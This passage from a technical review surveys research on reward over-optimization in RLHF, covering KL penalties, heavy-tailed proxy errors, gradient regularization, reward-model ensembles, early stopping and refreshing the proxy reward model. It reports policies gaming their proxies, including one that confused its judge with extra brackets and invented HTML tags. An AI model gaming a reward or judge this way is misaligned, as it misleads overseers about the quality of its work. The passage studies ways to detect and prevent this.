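| 0.3 | 0.04, 0.50, 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | −1.00 |

The best possible β raises the evaluator's average from 0.29 to 0.51. Training without a penalty and stopping in time would have given more than 0.97. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did.

Computing the penalty requires no evaluator calls, but choosing β does. A trainer can't tell from the proxy's scores that 0.63 is a good value and 0.3 a bad one, so they have to try several values and have the evaluator score the results.

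### When a small divergence permits a large error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a small KL divergence limits the harm from a wrong reward depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. If the reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

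The proof constructs such a policy by making the responses that score above t more common, until their total probability is c/t. Each contributes more than t, so the average rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/(chance of a score above t under the reference))

With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 once in 100 responses raises its average by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), raising the average by about 10 in the same way requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is.

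The heavy-tailed policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so the evaluator's average score need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, not that training would find one. They think it more likely that the proxy score and the divergence would both keep growing.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing β towards zero raises the average quality without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right about responses whose quality is above 1 or below −1. For the ordinary responses in between, it adds normal noise that averages to zero. A very high proxy score is then far more likely to come from an ordinary response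 with a large positive error than from an excellent response, so strong selection picks ordinary responses.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found no dramatic outliers. A policy that produced the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Current reward models therefore seem to have light tails, although a stronger search might find more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues attribute the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and quality, which a KL penalty doesn't remove. They conclude that RLHF's success so far can't be due to the penalty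 alone.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed case. It can also introduce a new error, for instance by teaching a stock-trading system to ignore very large losses.

### Flat optima and the accuracy of the proxy

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty because it slows training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the makers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 did so, but the makers of Kimi K2 kept it. They propose steering the policy towards regions where the proxy is more likely to be right, without limiting how far the policy moves.

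Their argument assumes that true quality changes gradually, so that two responses a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Suppose that the proxy's scores for such a pair differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. By the usual formula for preferences, the proxy then predicts the winner with a probability of at least σ(K), while the true probability is at most σ(Lδ). A standard inequality turns this gap into extra loss on comparisons of the policy's own responses, which must be at least

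2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (share of such pairs)

With Lδ = 0.1 and K = 2, the first factor is 0.25. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy's score produces many such pairs, so the proxy must be inaccurate there. Ackermann and colleagues show that such pairs are rare if small changes to the parameters hardly lower the proxy's average score. That result assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe a language model, and distance between two texts is hard to define. For text, the argument therefore only motivates the method, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

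The simplest version keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces its reference model with the current policy. If each cycle ran to its optimum, these reference resets would only weaken the penalty. Each cycle would multiply the probabilities by e^(r̂/β), so i cycles would give the same policy as a single run with β/i. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, no single value of β matched the resets. The gold reward model scored the trained model's summaries above reference summaries in 62.2% of cases with an ordinary penalty and 78.1% with resets. For three other models, resets changed this win rate from 68.5% to 76.4%, from 54.1% to 70.2%, and from 82.5% to 82.0%.

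Within each cycle, the length of the gradient jumped and then fell, with most of the fall coming after the reward had stopped rising. The proxy's loss on the policy's current responses fell with it. This supports the idea that long, apparently useless stretches of training lead to flatter regions where the proxy is more accurate, but it also means that resets need many more steps.

Gradient regularization aims for flat regions directly, by penalizing the squared length of the gradient. Differentiating that penalty would normally require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with a finite difference:

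1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters temporarily by a small amount ε along g, and compute the gradient g′ there.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The fraction (g′ − g)/ε approximates half the gradient of ‖g‖². The method computes g and g′ from the same sampled responses, so it adds little computation. In one setup, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the method increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

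The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. For general instructions, it gives the policy's win rate against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. For school mathematics, it gives accuracy after training with a small language model as the judge.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
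| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Training without a penalty nearly destroyed the 1.5B model's ability to solve the mathematics problems, 37.5% of which it had solved before training. In the 0.5B runs, the unpenalized policy learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answers. The gradient's norm increased as this began, which could serve as a warning that doesn't require an evaluator. The comparison still relied on the evaluator, because in the instruction runs the researchers used win rates to tune each penalty's strength and decide when to stop training.

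Flatness doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. When the three-response policy ends up always giving the worst response, the proxy gradient is zero and the optimum is perfectly flat. The penalty can also block improvements. Suppose a policy has two responses, with one logit for each. The proxy scores them 0 and 1, and the response scored 1 starts with a probability of 1%. With γ = 10, training stops when that probability reaches about 6%, even if the evaluator agrees that the response is better.

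### Scoring with several reward models

Another way to avoid regions where the proxy is inaccurate is to train several reward models and discount high scores on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes five models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The policy's reward is either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance.

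With best-of-n sampling, both conservative rules prevented over-optimization for n up to 12,500, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. A plain average did not prevent it with wrong labels, because one model that scores a response far too high can still raise the average. In policy-gradient training, the conservative rules only reduced over-optimization. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

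An ensemble needs no further evaluator labels, only five proxy scores per response. But the five models differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. If the comparisons favour long answers, all five models will probably learn to favour them too, and their agreement will hide the error. Rewards that measure different things are less likely to share a fault. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, an image generator trained only to include the requested objects began to leave out backgrounds, and adding a reward for human preference delayed this. Shortcuts could still dominate with enough training, so the researchers also recommend early stopping.

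### Stopping before the evaluator's score falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the proxy's and evaluator's scores often rise together and then separate. The paper represents a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is the inner product of this list with the list of rewards, so it is linear in the policy's list. The achievable lists form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Optimization moves through the polytope in the direction of the proxy's rewards. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the evaluator's rewards, both scores rise. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower the evaluator's score.

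With one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the evaluator's scores are 0, 1 and 0.5, the proxy's scores are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the responses start with equal probabilities.

| Point on the path | Probabilities | Proxy's average | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Path reaches a side | 0, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| End | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

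Training first moves probability from the worthless response to the other two. Once the worthless response has none left, the average proxy reward can rise only if probability moves away from the best response.

The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two reward lists, after removing the parts that can't affect which policy is better. Here, that means subtracting each list's average. Let ψ be the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy's list. Each unit of distance then raises the proxy's average by the length of its list times cos ψ. The evaluator's list may be as far as ψ + θ from the direction of travel, so its average could fall once ψ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos ψ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

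proxy's gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's list)

In the example, θ is 41° and the threshold is 0.49. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is 0.75 on the first stretch, above the threshold, and 0.14 along the side, below it. Training therefore stops at the corner, where the evaluator's average is 0.72. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is the best stopping point on the path for the worst evaluator within the angle θ, as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling.

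Such caution can stop training too early. If the proxy in the example were perfect, but the trainer knew only that θ was at most 41°, training would still stop at 0.91 instead of 1. Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem.

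The rule needs no evaluator calls during training, but estimating θ takes evaluator scores over the whole range of possible behaviour, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. A small angle between policy gradients doesn't show that θ is small. In the earlier three-response example, the initial gradients were 7° apart but the reward lists were 120° apart, because the rare bad response counts as much as the common ones in the lists. A language model also has far too many possible responses to measure distances between policies in this way.

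Developers of language models can instead have the evaluator score a sample of responses from time to time. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 1 point, so small declines will go unnoticed for a while. *EvalStop* (2026) simulates a platform that runs many training jobs and stops those whose evaluation scores indicate over-optimization. It stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimizing. The method has not yet been tested on real training runs. Stopping also doesn't correct the proxy's errors, so the policy can be no better than it was at its best point before the run stopped.

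### Ye and Benton's refresh loop

Retraining the proxy on the policy's latest outputs can extend how long the policy benefits from training against it. Ye and Benton trained a policy against a proxy until the evaluator's score began to fall, collected new written feedback from the evaluator, updated the proxy with it and resumed training.

Besides the short-story setting, Ye and Benton had Claude Haiku 4.5 plan a first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project. A copy of Haiku was the initial proxy, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the evaluator. Training directly on the evaluator took on the order of 100,000 scores. For each method that used fewer scores, they report how much of the gap it closed between the original policy and the one trained directly on the evaluator.

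| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never refreshed | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy refreshed through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer evaluator samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy refreshed by fine-tuning, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy refreshed by fine-tuning, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

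Even the results without refreshing the proxy reward model depend on the evaluator, because Ye and Benton used it to score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last checkpoint before the score fell.

In the prompt-based method, the evaluator model wrote a rubric after seeing ten outputs along with its own and the proxy's assessments of them. The researchers generated several such rubrics, measured how well the proxy agreed with the evaluator under each, and averaged the scores from the three rubrics with the highest agreement. They then trained in blocks of 50 steps and had the evaluator score 100 outputs after each block. They used most of the evaluator samples to choose rubrics and check for over-optimization, and only a few to write the rubrics.

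Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. With later rubrics, the proxy either gave nearly the highest score to everything or agreed with the evaluator at first and then failed quickly. For the research plans, the refreshed rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Choosing the outputs on which the proxy was least certain, or disagreed most with the evaluator, didn't help either.

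Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, worked much better. For the stories, the smallest version began with 3,000 evaluator assessments and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. Starting with too few assessments can make the proxy worse, since the first small batch of fine-tuning data lowered its agreement with the evaluator before more data raised it. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the difference between 80% and 100% is less certain than the difference between either and 8%.

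The type of feedback mattered as well as the amount. A proxy trained only on the evaluator's numerical scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest version. A proxy trained only on the written critiques did as well as one trained on both. Liu and colleagues' judges also worked better when they had copied the evaluator's reasoning. Critiques include the reasons a story is poor, which scores leave out, and those reasons may carry over to stories unlike any in the data.

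### What agreement with the evaluator predicts

A short calculation motivates Ye and Benton's measure of agreement, the correlation between the proxy's and the evaluator's advantages. If a small step of size η changes the probability of each response by ηπ(y)Â(y), where Â is the proxy's advantage and A the evaluator's, then the evaluator's average changes by

η × average of Â(y)A(y)

A positive correlation should therefore mean that training helps. Rubrics with a higher correlation usually led to better policies, but the evaluator's score sometimes fell in later rounds while the correlation was still positive. A more exact estimate from the gradients also overwhelmingly predicted improvement even when the score was falling.

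Ye and Benton suggest that a policy improves only gradually but can suddenly become incoherent or far too long-winded. An estimate based on slopes at the current parameters would miss such a collapse. Measuring the correlation well also takes about 1,000 evaluator samples, ten times as many as one of their checks for a falling score. The correlation is therefore more useful for choosing between proxies before a stretch of training than for deciding when to stop.

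### Undoing over-optimization

Refreshing the proxy often doesn't repair a policy that has already over-optimized. Part of the reason is that the policy gradient can reinforce a response only as often as the policy produces it. Suppose a refreshed proxy correctly scores a good response at 1 and a bad one at −1, and the policy has one logit for each and a step size of 1. Even with exact gradients, the good response needs about 27 steps to return to a probability of 50% if it has fallen to 1%, about 250 steps from 0.1%, and about 2,500 from 0.01%. With eight sampled responses per prompt, most updates wouldn't include the good response.

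The alternative is to keep the new proxy and restart the policy from its original parameters. Ye and Benton did this with the story writer, using proxies from different rounds. Retraining against the second- or third-round proxy recovered the whole gap, but using the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the original model's stories, did not. All the proxies agreed with the evaluator about equally well at the start, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed with it better. The evaluator's feedback on the earlier, failed policies was therefore still useful.

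Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reached similar conclusions with much smaller models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their evaluator, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. Restarting from the original policy every round was reliable, while policies that continued from an over-optimized one often failed to recover. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Over-optimization shrank each round, but a little remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third.

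### When refreshing reinforces the error

A proxy that is too simple can mislead the policy even if the evaluator constantly corrects it. In the earlier design example, the true quality is x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. Suppose the policy chooses x and the proxy is cx, with one adjustable parameter c that is refit after every small step so that the proxy's score at the current x is exactly right. Each refit sets c, which is also the proxy's slope, to 1 − x. This slope is positive for every x below 1, so the policy passes the best point and continues to x = 1, where the quality is zero.

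The policy gradient ignores how moving x changes the next proxy. Here, c falls by 1 for each unit that x rises, which changes the proxy's score at a rate of −x. Adding this to 1 − x gives the true slope, 1 − 2x. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives the general form of this missing term and argues that without it a policy can exploit the proxy's errors and then supply training data that reinforce them. In the paper's small simulations, this was most likely when the proxy was too small to represent true quality, and a larger proxy often helped. As with a synthetic gradient, the policy and the proxy can settle together at a point that is bad for both.

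The exact term takes too much computation for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues replace it with an approximation. It lowers a response's score if the proxy overrates the response and training on it would change that score a lot. To identify what the proxy overrates, the evaluator must judge the candidate responses. A less demanding version estimates the overrating from how the proxy's predictions changed in its latest update.

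They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using a proxy in which only the final layer was trained. On 817 questions designed to elicit false answers, a separate judge preferred the version with evaluator judgements to ordinary refreshing in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The version that uses fewer resources won 55%, which is only modest evidence of a benefit. Neither version can correct the evaluator's mistakes, because refreshing treats the evaluator's judgements as true.
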